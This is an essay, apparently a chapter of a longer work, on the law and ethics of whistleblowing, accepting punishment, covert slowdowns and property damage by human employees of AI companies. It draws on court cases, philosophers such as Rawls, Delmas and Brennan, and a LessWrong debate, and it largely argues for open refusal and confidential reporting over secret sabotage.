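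AI staff usually receive part of their pay as shares that vest, or become theirs, over time. People who leave lose their unvested shares, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. They may also struggle to find similar work. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that AI companies increasingly sue competitors and former employees over trade secrets. In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. A company that could be sued itself has a good reason not to hire someone whose last employer accuses them of taking files.

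Criminal law covers fewer disclosures than many people assume. The US Code's *Economic espionage* chapter sets a maximum of ten years in prison for stealing a trade secret, but prosecutors must prove that the person intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. An employee who shows a failed test to a legislator probably doesn't intend anyone to profit. The maximum rises to 15 years and a $5 million fine if the person intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Someone who posted a model's weights online could face this higher maximum, since she would find it hard to deny knowing that foreign governments would download them.

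The main federal law on computer misuse also covers less than it appears to. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people who are allowed to open information don't break the law's ban on exceeding authorised access merely by using it for a purpose their employer forbids. But California's own computer-crime law can also cover copying data without permission, and the company can sue over a leaked trade secret even if nobody profited. If the leaker acted wilfully and maliciously, a federal court can award up to twice the damages on top of the damages themselves.

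### The cases so far

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is the best-known AI employee to go to prison over company secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets about AI (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). The judge later threw out the seven espionage counts but kept the seven theft counts, each with a maximum of ten years (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

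Two other cases concern OpenAI. In October 2026 the FBI arrested one of its engineers. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The same week, Stanciuc's *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (2026) reported the company's allegation that a former employee had sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple. No court has yet found either allegation true.

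Nothing published so far suggests that any of these three people acted from conscience, so the cases are a poor guide to how a court would treat someone who did. They show that the maximum sentence can be many times the actual one, and that some methods are risky whatever the motive. An employee who sends files to her personal email to prove that a model is dangerous leaves the same records as someone stealing them, and a good motive doesn't make it legal to bug a meeting she isn't part of.

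### Confidential reports that trade-secret law protects

Congress added a protection for whistleblowers to federal trade-secret law in 2016. Its purpose, as quoted by the law firm Troutman, is to ensure that employers "cannot bully whistleblowers" by threatening to sue them for theft. Under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, nobody is liable under any federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A whistleblower can also use the secret in a lawsuit if she files any document containing it under seal. Contractors and consultants have the same protection.

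The word "suspected" helps her, because she doesn't have to be right. She can show a lawyer the evidence and ask whether the company has broken the law. But the immunity has several limits:

- It doesn't cover journalists, outside assessors such as METR, or the public.
- It appears to cover only American officials, so an engineer in San Francisco shouldn't count on it when she writes to the European Commission's AI Office.
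- It applies to trade-secret law. A company might still sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, although courts can refuse to enforce such an agreement against someone who reports a crime.
- It doesn't excuse getting into files that she had no permission to open.
- It doesn't cover a danger that she knows to be legal.

The last limit leaves a gap for employees who rely on California's SB 53, which protects some reports of catastrophic dangers even when no law has been broken. If such a report contains a trade secret, the federal immunity may not apply. The employee could argue that suing her over the report would be illegal retaliation, but describing the danger without revealing the secret would be safer. She should also ask her lawyer whether the company may have broken any part of SB 53, because the immunity could then cover her report.

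The immunity also may not spare her a lawsuit. An insurer sued an employee who said he had taken documents for his lawyer. In 2016 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because he hadn't yet proved what he meant to do with them. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a 2018 ruling for a dismissed manager who had given her lawyer documents in a discrimination case. Her employer had counterclaimed for trade-secret theft, and she defeated the counterclaim partly because a court order had required the disclosure.

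An employee should also check whether her contract mentions the immunity. Employers have to include a notice of it or refer to a policy that does. An employer that gave her no notice can still sue her, but it can't recover its legal fees or the extra damages for malice.

### Why accept a punishment

In *Letter from a Birmingham Jail*, King wrote that someone who breaks an unjust law openly and stays in jail to rouse the community's conscience shows "the very highest respect for law". He contrasted such people with segregationists who evaded or defied court rulings they disliked. Rawls also thought that accepting the legal consequences showed fidelity to law and helped to prove the protester's sincerity.

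King's argument applies well to AI staff who break the law, because they usually support the law they break. An employee who demands an exemption has to explain why anyone else with a strong conviction shouldn't get one.

Accepting punishment also discourages rash imitation. Suber notes that King's willingness to go to jail kept onlookers from thinking he was a criminal getting away with it. The prospect of a penalty can make the employee herself more careful too, since someone who expects to lose her job over a leak has a strong reason to reread the test report first. But a penalty is better at screening out people who care little than people who are wrong. A fanatic will accept it gladly, while a careful colleague with better evidence may decide not to leak because her children need her health insurance.

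### Why the penalty may be wrong

The American historian Howard Zinn wrote *Disobedience and Democracy* (1968) in reply to a pamphlet by the Supreme Court justice Abe Fortas. Fortas thought protesters should accept their punishment once the courts had upheld the law. Zinn rejected this duty, arguing that if a protest is right, punishing it is another injustice, which people may also protest.

Zinn's argument is most convincing when the punishment enforces the wrong being protested, as when Alabama jailed people for sitting together on a bus. It is weaker when an AI employee is convicted of computer misuse, because the conviction doesn't enforce anything she opposes. She could still object that the sentence is too harsh. Rawls himself, as quoted by Brownlee, accepted that a penalty might be "far more than one should reasonably be ready to accept", and gave this as a reason for breaking a lesser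 law instead. The political theorist William Scheuerman also thinks we can't reasonably expect people to accept very long sentences or heavy fines.

Punishment may also stop dissenters from helping others later, as the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt pointed out. A safety researcher in prison can't easily explain a test result to a congressional committee or check whether the company has fixed the fault. This is a good reason for a judge to be lenient, but the researcher should be wary of using it to excuse herself from accepting punishment, since anyone can think their own freedom is important to the cause.

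Dworkin thought the government had a "special responsibility" to soften the predicament of people who disobey from conscience, if it could do so without great damage to other policies. A prosecutor can drop the case or choose the least serious charge, and a judge can impose a token sentence. Dworkin didn't think people who disobey had a moral duty to accept punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered accepting it good strategy for people protesting against injustice or a bad policy, but he didn't require it of those who simply couldn't obey in good conscience.

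Brownlee proposes two legal defences. One would excuse people who acted on a deep and sincere conviction, because it is hard to demand that they betray it. The other, necessity, would justify restrained lawbreaking in response to a threat to people's basic needs. She thinks the first defence suits civil disobedients better than private objectors, because she regards openness as a sign of conviction.

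Greenawalt gives the best reason to be cautious about leniency. Officials who excuse justified lawbreaking will sometimes excuse unjustified lawbreaking by mistake, and other people may draw the wrong lesson even when officials judge correctly. If conscience were a complete defence to taking trade secrets, anyone who took them to a rival company could claim to have acted out of concern for public safety. A lighter sentence for someone who can show restraint and reasonable evidence is a better compromise than acquitting anyone who is sincere.

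### What counts as evasion

Writers who say that people who commit civil disobedience must accept punishment can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists submitting to arrest and prosecution, pleading guilty, offering no defence, and not complaining about the sentence. Delmas argues that not evading the law requires only submitting to arrest and prosecution.

Daniel Ellsberg's conduct supports her view. In June 1971 he hid from the FBI for nearly two weeks while more newspapers received copies of the Pentagon Papers, then surrendered in Boston and said he was prepared to answer for the consequences. He pleaded not guilty to charges that carried up to 115 years in prison. In 1973 the judge dismissed the case because of government misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. If Ellsberg had pleaded guilty, the public would have learned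 less about the government without learning anything more about the war.

A defendant can contest a charge and still accept the law's authority, because a trial exists to decide whether the accused broke the law. Clive Ponting, a British defence official, anonymously sent a member of Parliament documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship in the Falklands War. He admitted to investigators that he had sent them but pleaded not guilty to breaking the Official Secrets Act. At his trial in 1985, the judge told the jury that the public interest was whatever the government of the day said it was, but the jury acquitted him.

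Pleading necessity isn't evasion either, but it is unlikely to succeed for AI staff. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states refused the defence to people who had disrupted a tax office in protest at American policy in El Salvador. It ruled that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law that isn't itself the object of the protest, partly because protesters can always petition Congress. Nearly all lawbreaking by AI staff would be indirect. State courts apply their own rules to charges such as trespass, but they too usually ask whether the defendant had a lawful alternative.

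Fleeing is evasion, even when fear of an unfair trial excuses it, as it may have for Snowden. Lasting anonymity is also evasion if an employee has broken a law she considers legitimate and never intends to answer for it. It is not evasion if she stays anonymous only until the regulator has the evidence. Nor is it evasion to use a reporting channel that the law makes anonymous, because she has then done nothing that calls for punishment.

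### When the accused company decides the penalty

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defined punishment, in its standard sense, as a penalty that an authority set up by the legal system imposes for breaking legal rules. He treated penalties for breaking other rules, such as a school's, as secondary cases. By that definition a dismissal is at most a secondary case, and a manager who quietly moves a critic to a dull project may not admit that the move is a penalty.

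In a criminal court, the judge should have no stake in the result, and the defendant can see the evidence and appeal. A company that dismisses its critic acts as both accuser and judge, and it gains if people stop believing her. It doesn't have to publish its evidence, as the dismissals at OpenAI in 2026 showed. It may have more reason to punish a true accusation than a false one, because it can embarrass a critic who wrongly says that a model failed a test by publishing the result, but it can't answer a true claim that way.

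King's argument doesn't apply to a dismissal, because accepting one doesn't express respect for the law. Rawls's argument about sincerity still applies, since losing a salary is the same sacrifice whoever imposes it. An employee can't expect a company to pay her for work she refuses to do, but she may contest her dismissal or sue for retaliation, and doing so is no sign of insincerity.

Damages for breach of contract are a mixed case, because a court orders them but the money goes to the company. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker did nothing wrong but still owes the owner for the furniture. Similarly, an employee who was right to break a confidentiality agreement might owe the company for a real trade secret that she also exposed. But she wouldn't owe it for sales lost when customers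 learned that its model had failed a safety test, because the company had no right to make those sales by hiding the failure.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. The following month, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose vested equity. In two cases Vox examined, the company gave people seven days to decide whether to sign long, complicated documents.

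Kokotajlo refused to sign. The New York Times later valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, and he estimated it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he was refusing only to make a new promise.

The day after Vox's first article, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Later in May, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. This meant Kokotajlo could keep the equity he had been prepared to give up.

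His refusal is still good evidence of sincerity, because the loss he expected when he decided is what matters. But he had broken no rule, so it would be odd to call the threatened loss a punishment that he ought to accept. Vested equity is pay for work already done, and OpenAI was threatening to take it from people who wouldn't agree to stay silent. A company can fairly stop paying someone who leaves, but it isn't entitled to take back her past wages.

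The threat also distorted what outsiders could learn. If ten people leave a safety team and nine say nothing, the public may conclude that only one is worried, when the other nine may be silent because they signed the agreement. Everyone who signed had also promised not to mention the agreement, so someone who refused was one of the few people who could safely describe it.

SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts that stop safety staff from making the disclosures it protects. The law doesn't give people a general right to criticise a former employer in public, so an agreement could still keep someone from telling a newspaper what she may tell the attorney general. Sofia Liguori revealed a lifetime ban on criticism at Google DeepMind, which shows that the problem didn't end when OpenAI changed its policy.

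### The same loss for two employees

Suppose two employees of the same company each give up $200,000 in shares to speak publicly about a dangerous model. The figures are invented.

| | Researcher | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth before, including the shares | $8,000,000 | $250,000 |
| Wealth after | $7,800,000 | $50,000 |
| Share of wealth lost | 2.5% | 80% |
| Right to stay in the country | Citizen | Work visa tied to the job |
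| Chance of similar work | Two offers already | Must find an employer that will sponsor a visa |

The researcher would have to give up $6.4 million to lose the same share of her wealth as the engineer. Comparing shares of wealth still understates the difference, because the engineer may also have to leave the country. Someone in the United States on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave.

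The engineer and the researcher each gave up $200,000, but the sacrifice is much better evidence of the engineer's conviction because the loss mattered more to the engineer. A newspaper that reported only the sum would be accurate, but readers also need to know what the money meant to the person who lost it. An engineer who only signs a petition may be risking more than a famous researcher who resigns.

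Silence is even harder to interpret. Suppose ten researchers and ten engineers are equally alarmed, but the likely penalty keeps two researchers and nine engineers quiet. The public then hears from eight researchers and one engineer, and may think that few engineers are worried. An executive could truthfully say "hardly any of our engineers have complained" and make the same mistake.

Colleagues can reduce this difference by paying for a lawyer or keeping a fund for people who lose their jobs. Someone whose losses the fund covers offers weaker proof of sincerity, but that matters little if she brings a test result that others can check. When both employees have seen the same evidence, the researcher should speak in public, and the engineer can confirm the evidence confidentially to the regulator.

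## Judging covert slowdowns and secret resistance

An engineer who can't risk losing her salary or visa may consider staying in her job and secretly doing less. Such a slowdown fails nearly every part of Rawls's definition of civil disobedience. She hides it, appeals to nobody and hopes to escape the penalty. She usually breaks only her contract, not a law. Brownlee, who treats openness as a sign of conviction, would also doubt her sincerity.

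A secret act can still be right. People who hid Jewish families from the Nazis, for example, had to lie to their neighbours. The philosophers Candice Delmas and Jason Brennan have both defended secret resistance in general terms, but they were writing mainly about governments, so their arguments may not apply to employees resisting a company.

### From a duty to obey to a duty to resist

Philosophers have usually given one of four reasons for obeying the law. Delmas argues that each of these reasons also supports a duty to resist injustice.

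1. People have a natural duty to support just institutions. When institutions do serious wrong, the same duty requires people to challenge and repair them. The wrongs Delmas has in mind include official misconduct and keeping the public ignorant of important matters.
2. Fairness requires people who benefit from a shared arrangement to do their part in it. If the arrangement harms or exploits others, they should stop complying and stop profiting from it. Leaving may cost them too much, and the victims may need insiders who can change things, so they may have to resist from within.
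3. People should rescue others from grave danger if they can do so without unreasonable risk. Delmas extends this duty to people far away and to dangers that social institutions create.
4. Members of a political community owe one another respect for their dignity. If the law treats some members as inferiors, the others shouldn't take part in the insult.

She then argues that some of these duties can call for uncivil acts. In *All About Incivility*, an interview with NU Political Review, she gives the example of people who illegally shelter and transport migrants. They have to work in secret because the police would otherwise stop them. Their aim is to get particular people out of danger, not to send the public a message, and the duty to rescue can justify that even if the law never changes.

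Delmas calls the duty to resist imperfect, meaning that each person may decide when and how to carry it out, and she accepts that other moral reasons can outweigh it. The duty doesn't demand heroic sacrifice, but it forbids doing nothing when that would support the injustice. So it doesn't require any particular engineer to slow down her work, because she could do her part by writing to a regulator or backing up a colleague who refuses a task.

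Delmas's idea of resistance can cover acts by a company's staff, since it includes lawful acts, covert acts and acts against corporations. She counts slowdowns as a form of resistance, but she lists them alongside petitions, strikes and boycotts, which people normally carry out in the open.

Two of her four grounds seem to fit AI staff best, and neither gives much support to a secret slowdown. The duty to rescue is clearest when someone is in evident danger and the rescuer can help, but the danger from AI is disputed, and one engineer working slowly may help nobody. Fairness requires people to stop profiting from a harmful arrangement, but an engineer who secretly slows down still draws her full salary.

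### The limits Delmas sets

Delmas doesn't think that acting on principle is enough. She points out in NU Political Review that the Ku Klux Klan also broke the law for a cause its members believed in. Her constraints, collected from the book and the interview, are these:

1. The cause must be worthwhile, and the means must be reasonably related to it and in proportion to the injustice.
2. Resisters must respect other people's interests, especially in life and bodily integrity.
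3. They must respect pluralism, everyone's equal standing and everyone's interest in not being dominated, which means living under someone else's unchecked power.
4. They must respect the constitutional system of basic rights.
5. They should "generally seek the least harmful course of action feasible" for reaching their goal, as Ten-Herng Lai quotes Delmas in a review.
6. Any violence must be necessary as well as proportionate.

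The word "generally" in the fifth constraint allows exceptions. Someone who stages an illegal street performance, for example, may want to make as big a scene as possible, and Delmas has no objection if nobody gets hurt.

A secret slowdown injures no one directly, so it may satisfy the second constraint. It is less likely to satisfy the fifth, because an employee can usually refuse openly or report the danger without deceiving anyone. It is also hard to reconcile with the third, because an engineer who secretly decides how fast a project may go has power over her colleagues and the public that they cannot question, though far less than the chief executive has.

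### Brennan on defending other people

Brennan's *When All Else Fails* (2018) argues from self-defence that people may resist an official's wrongful act whenever they could resist the same act by a private person. He calls this moral parity. If a man with a knife asks where your friend is hiding, most people accept that you may lie to him and, if lying fails, use force. Many think government officials are different, and that citizens may only complain, sue or vote them out. Brennan calls this the special immunity thesis and can find no good argument for it. He thinks justified resistance to officials can include deceit, sabotage and disobeying orders from inside the government.

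Hirschman described leaving, complaining and staying loyal as the ways people respond when an organisation goes wrong. Brennan adds resistance as a fourth. He is mainly interested in resistance meant to protect people, such as lying to the man with the knife to save a friend, rather than in changing laws.

His argument should be easier to apply to a company than to a state, because hardly anyone thinks executives have a special immunity. If an executive were about to release a deadly virus, an employee could certainly lie to stop him. The difficulty is meeting the ordinary conditions for defending someone. The defender must reasonably believe that a wrongful attack is coming, that deception is necessary to stop it, and that the harm she does is proportionate.

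A secret slowdown rarely meets these conditions. It only delays the model a little, whereas the lie at the door sends the attacker away. It isn't necessary if the employee could take her evidence to a regulator. It also deceives many people who threaten nobody, such as the colleague who has to finish the employee's work at the weekend. Brennan's theory would support her much better if she had a single chance to stop a plainly wrongful act.

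### Objections to secret judgment

Michael Sevel, reviewing Delmas's book, objects that she never makes clear whether the reasons for obeying the law entail a duty to resist or are only compatible with one. He also criticises an idea she takes from the economist Amartya Sen, that it is easier to recognise injustice than to say what justice is. That idea works for segregation, but it is much less helpful to someone judging whether the chance of a catastrophe is 10% or 0.1%.

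Delmas admits that people can be sincere and terribly wrong. Lai gives the example of activists who murdered abortion providers. To guard against such errors, Delmas wants people to cultivate vigilance (watching for propaganda and self-deception) and open-mindedness (discussing moral questions with others and being ready to change). Lai answers that these virtues depend partly on luck, since nobody fully controls whom they meet or what they hear.

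Secrecy raises the risk that a resister's plan will turn out badly, because she can't ask a sceptical colleague whether it is sensible without giving it away. She will probably discuss it only with people who already agree. In NU Political Review, Delmas calls resistance a collective task and says it is important that people "talk to each other all the time". People who shelter migrants together can do that among themselves, but an engineer who slows down her work alone has no such group.

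James Greenwood-Reeves raises the problem of unforeseen harm. Delmas replies that nobody can foresee the long-term harm of going along with injustice either. That is true, but it gives no reason to prefer a secret act to an open one. If an open refusal causes unexpected harm, other people know the cause and can respond.

A review of Delmas's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the question of whether victims of an injustice may refuse to let someone else fight for them. Victims are often the ones who suffer when resistance fails. The people at risk from AI never appointed an engineer to resist on their behalf, and if she acts in secret, they can't tell her to stop.

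Some critics also say that uncivil tactics backfire. HistPhil's *Uncivil Civil Society* (2021) answers that the research they cite is about violence, whereas an act can be uncivil merely because it is covert. The correction is fair, but it doesn't show that secret slowdowns work.

The biggest problem is that most of the examples involve people in very different situations from AI company staff. Delmas has since edited a collection of essays with the philosopher Avia Pasternak. According to Collegium de Lyon's *The Ethics of Uncivil Protest and Resistance* (2026), its contributors think philosophers have drawn the line between civil and uncivil protest too rigidly, and they defend acts ranging from riots to prison escapes. Prisoners can't resign, and neither could the forced labourers in German arms factories who worked as slowly as they dared during the Second World War. In *Weapons of the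 Weak* (1985), the political scientist James C. Scott described poor Malaysian villagers who relied on foot-dragging and false compliance largely because open defiance was too dangerous. An AI engineer whose visa is tied to their job has something in common with these people, but a well-paid researcher with two other job offers has very little.

### The call to stop doing good work

In March 2026, just after OpenAI made its Pentagon agreement, people on social media were telling its employees to quit. A writer on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the risks of AI, addressed a post to them, *OpenAI employees*, which argued that they had no duty to resign but were "obligated to stop doing good work". Some of its advice was only to stop making an extra effort, but some involved pretending.

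Many readers objected, and one downvoted the post "for advocating dishonesty". The writer later conceded that it was a quick response to events and asked whether to replace it with something better. The post made a weak case for deceiving an employer. It listed the military contract alongside complaints about spam, fake pictures and the price of computer memory, and a critic replied that such things were at best reasons to quit and protest.

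The replies contained better arguments on both sides. The best case for a secret slowdown, which draws partly on Delmas and Brennan, is roughly this. The company is knowingly putting strangers in grave danger, and it has ignored or punished people who said so. If a worried engineer resigns or refuses, the company will replace her with a less worried one who works harder. If she stays and works slowly, she keeps that person out of the job, and the delay gives governments time to act. The company also has no right to her best work, since it recruited her with promises it then broke.

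The point about replacement is partly right, because companies can replace someone who has left more easily than they can notice someone who has slowed down. But the delay is usually tiny. Suppose 200 equally productive engineers work on a model for a year, and one of them secretly halves their output. The team loses one four-hundredth of its output, which is about a day. If twenty engineers did the same, they might delay the model by 18 days, but twenty people would find it hard to keep that secret. If they all refused openly, they would have a good chance of getting the board's attention.

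She should also notice that the plan suits her, since she keeps her salary and has an easier week. Kokotajlo's readiness to lose most of his family's wealth was evidence that he meant what he said, but someone who slows down secretly gives no such evidence, even to herself. After six months she may not know whether she is resisting or has just lost interest in her job.

### A company that broke its promises first

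The LessWrong post argued that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its staff before any staff thought of betraying the company. OpenAI had promised to be open and to work for the benefit of humanity, but then it sought profits and took military work. If staff had an unwritten duty to further the company's aims, they had taken it on under false pretences. The critic who had argued most strongly for honesty called this "a legit point", but said that anyone who recommends underhanded methods should first list the underhanded things the target has done. Otherwise people could use the same argument against any unpopular company.

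The post compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating the other, but both do better over time if they cooperate. It argued that it would be foolish to keep cooperating with a player who always cheats. Another participant replied that in a more realistic version, players sometimes cheat by accident or misread each other's moves. Each may then feel repeatedly betrayed, and if they retaliate every time, they can destroy a partnership that both wanted to keep.

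Both comparisons overlook what an employee can do openly. When one side breaks an agreement, the other can usually demand that it keep its word, do less in return, or end the agreement. If a builder stops following the plans, the owner may stop paying him, but she shouldn't let him carry on working for cheques she knows will bounce. Similarly, OpenAI's broken promises could release an engineer from any duty to work late for the mission, but they wouldn't entitle her to take full pay for work she only pretends to do, or to mislead colleagues who broke no promise to her.

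### Honesty and the way out

The best case against the slowdown is that it undermines trust. One participant in the LessWrong thread said that every contract has a hidden clause: "I am not trying to screw you over with this agreement." If people couldn't rely on that, they would have to check everything their colleagues did, and most useful cooperation would take too much effort to be worth starting. The critics thought the honourable course was to quit, because an OpenAI employee can leave and earn a good living elsewhere.

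Another participant thought it would be worse for an existing employee to turn on the company than for someone to join it intending to do a bad job. Once people learn that an honest colleague may secretly change sides, they have to wonder about all their honest colleagues, and the employee may begin to wonder about herself too. This participant would make an exception only if the fate of the world were at stake and the evidence were much stronger. Many alarmed employees think the fate of the world is at stake, so whether the exception covers them depends on how good their evidence is.

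Other participants doubted that the hidden clause requires so much. One said that employees agree to do certain work for pay and don't promise to maximise the company's interests. Nobody thinks an excellent engineer is dishonest if she accepts a promotion and turns out to be a mediocre manager. The critic replied that companies such as SpaceX recruit people who believe in a mission, so their staff take on more obligations than waiters do.

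The British Court of Appeal decided a similar question in 1972, after railway unions in a pay dispute told their members to follow the rule book to the letter, which badly disrupted the trains. The court held that the members were breaking their contracts because they were following the rules in order to disrupt the railway. Lord Denning, one of the judges, compared them to a hired driver who deliberately goes slowly so that his passenger misses a train. The driver does take the passenger to the station, but no one would say he has kept the bargain. The comparison supports the idea of a hidden clause against wrecking the work on purpose, but it doesn't show that staff must give the company everything they have.

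The case for quitting also has weaknesses. Not everyone can leave as easily as the critics assumed, and resigning doesn't protect the people in danger if the work continues unchanged. A company that can always trust its staff can also do harm more efficiently, as some obedient bureaucracies have. But these points mostly support refusing or reporting the danger. They support deception only when the open options would fail and deception would probably work.

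### Working to rule in the open

Some participants pointed out that workers have long used the work-to-rule, which requires no lying. Staff do exactly what their contracts and the rules require, and withhold the extra effort on which most workplaces depend. One participant thought this was probably right if the employer was evil, but distinguished it from dishonest forms of sabotage.

An engineer could tell her manager that she will work her contracted hours on her assigned tasks, but won't work overtime or volunteer for anything extra until the company reports a failed safety test to the regulator. Her manager can answer her, change the schedule or move her to other work. Her colleagues know why she leaves on time and can decide whether to join her. She still has to help in an emergency. She should also expect a penalty, because American labour law generally doesn't protect slowdowns even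 when staff announce them, and the railway case shows that British law may treat a work-to-rule as a breach of contract.

Salaried engineers' contracts seldom specify how much they must produce, so unlike train drivers, they may have no clear rule to work to. An engineer can solve this by stating what she will and won't do.

Someone who quietly stops working at weekends isn't necessarily deceiving anyone, since she never promised to work then and her manager can see that she isn't there. She becomes deceptive when she leads her manager to believe something false about the work, for example by saying that a task needs three weeks when she knows it needs one. A covert slowdown almost always involves such deception eventually, because managers ask how the work is going.

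### Slow work, bad work and safety research

An engineer who works slowly may delay a model, but one who works badly may leave faults in a model that the company may still release on the original date. The LessWrong post treated the two as much the same thing. If an engineer opposes the model because it might harm people, working badly would make that harm more likely. One participant predicted that some staff would stop doing good work while others carried on, which would make the system less safe without slowing it down.

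The objection is strongest for safety researchers. A participant worried about the race between companies called poor work on alignment "literally one of the worst things one could do". A tester who secretly puts in less effort may miss the failure that would have persuaded the board to stop. Staff who slow down only on other work can still set back safety research, because safety teams use the same computers and much of the same software as everyone else.

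Participants also disagreed about whether slowing OpenAI would help. Some feared that a less careful rival would win the race. Another replied that if two of the three leading companies fell behind, the third would feel less pressure and might slow down too. Either could be right, since nobody knows how the rivals would react. Open protest carries the same uncertainty, but rivals and governments can at least see it and respond, whereas a company that doesn't know why its competitor is late has no reason to slow down.

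### Hiding a fugitive and hiding a slowdown

The people who helped fugitive slaves reach Canada are the best precedent for secret resistance, and the sanctuary workers Delmas discusses are their modern counterparts. Secrecy was much less morally objectionable in their case than it would be for an AI engineer.

A family that hid a fugitive from slave catchers was protecting a particular person, who would have been taken away if the family had told the truth. An engineer who hides that she is slowing down her work mainly protects her own job. The people she hopes to save remain in as much danger as before unless the delay leads to something else. Protecting her job isn't shameful, especially if her right to stay in the country depends on it, but it can't justify as much deception as saving someone from slavery.

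The fugitive could also say that he wanted to escape, and he could leave if he distrusted his hosts. The arguments for and against slavery were public, so a family in Ohio didn't need inside information to know that slavery was wrong. The engineer's case rests on a claim about a model that only a few people can check, and they can't correct it if she never tells them.

Her mistakes may also stay hidden after the work is finished. The family could often learn whether the fugitive had reached safety, but an engineer who slows down a sound project gets no sign that she was wrong. Her colleagues may draw false conclusions too. If she half-heartedly tests a new way of detecting dangerous behaviour and reports that it doesn't work, the team may abandon a good method, and other researchers may not try it again for years.

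If the company finds out, honest people will suffer. Managers may suspect everyone who ever raised a concern and give them less access to the models. They may also disbelieve the next tester who says that a project needs another month.

### A delay she can answer for

Some secret delays may still be justified. Suppose a regulator's inspectors will arrive tomorrow morning, and tonight an executive orders an engineer to delete the results of a failed safety test. If she refuses, he will delete them himself within minutes. She says she will take care of it, leaves the results where they are, and in the morning tells the inspectors what he ordered her to do and how she answered.

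She has lied to one person, for one night, to stop an act that is plainly wrong however dangerous the model really is. Her lie fits Brennan's conditions for defending others well, since a particular wrongdoer is about to act and an honest answer would let him succeed. She also respects Delmas's constraints, because she harms no one and it is hard to think of a gentler way to save the evidence. By nine o'clock the inspectors can judge both the executive's conduct and hers.

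If an engineer has no inspectors to tell and plans to continue resisting in secret for a year, she would be imposing her judgment on everyone who depends on her work without their knowledge. If she has strong evidence and could lose her visa, she would do better to report the danger confidentially to a regulator. Like secret resistance, a confidential report keeps her name from her employer, but it also gives the evidence to someone who can act on it or tell her that she is mistaken.

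## Judging damage to property and to AI systems

An engineer who slows down her work withholds her own effort, while someone who wrecks a server or corrupts a model damages what other people have made. Many people would call that damage violent even if nobody gets hurt. Rawls required civil disobedience to be nonviolent but didn't say whether breaking things counts as violence, and later writers disagree about it.

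### Whether breaking things is violent

Rawls ruled out injury and also wrote that "any interference with the civil liberties of others" makes an act harder to recognise as civil disobedience. That could rule out much damage, since people who smash machines interfere with the owner's freedom to use them.

Raz's ambulance strike is one reason to doubt that violence always disqualifies an act, because a lawful strike can hurt far more people than a broken window. Brownlee has argued that violence can also carry a clear message. A protester who sets himself on fire, for example, shows how strongly he feels. The philosopher John Morreall went further and described an attack on a slave owner who is chasing a runaway as justified violent civil disobedience. The attack may well be right, but it seems more accurate to call it a rescue, because the attacker isn't asking the slave owner to reconsider.

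The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two reasons for counting property damage as violence, both in the work of the English philosopher John Locke. One is that property is an extension of its owner, which is plausible for a family's home but much less so for a corporation's computers. The other is that someone who attacks your property may attack you next, which depends on the circumstances. Staff who find smashed machines and no explanation have good reason to be frightened, more than if they found a colleague waiting for the police beside one broken machine.

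Property damage can also mean very different things. A man might burn his own draft card in protest, or burn a cross to terrify his Black neighbours. Delmas and some others therefore treat property damage as a third category, neither violent nor nonviolent, which people have to judge case by case. Other scholars say that damage can be nonviolent if it is minor and clearly related to the protest. Either view is better than a blanket rule, because both require people to consider what the protester broke and who depended on it.

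### Hammering on warheads

In September 1980 eight Christian pacifists, including the Catholic priest Daniel Berrigan and his brother Philip, walked into a General Electric plant in King of Prussia, Pennsylvania. They hammered on two nose cones for nuclear warheads, poured blood on documents and prayed until the police came. They called themselves the Plowshares Eight, after the biblical prophecy that nations will beat their swords into ploughshares. A jury convicted them, and some received sentences of up to ten years. After a decade of appeals, a judge reduced the sentences to time already served.

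The Plowshares activists gave no warning, but afterwards they hid nothing and waited for arrest. A destructive act can therefore be public, and a covert slowdown need not break anything. An employee has to justify secrecy and destruction separately, and someone who secretly corrupts a model has to justify both.

Later activists copied the method. In 2012 three of them, including an 82-year-old nun, Megan Rice, cut through the fences of a uranium store in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and chipped at its wall with a hammer. A jury convicted them of sabotage, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2015 because they had not meant to weaken the country's defences. The court was right to distinguish a symbolic act from an attempt to disable something. The activists still put other people at serious risk, since guards at such a place may shoot intruders.

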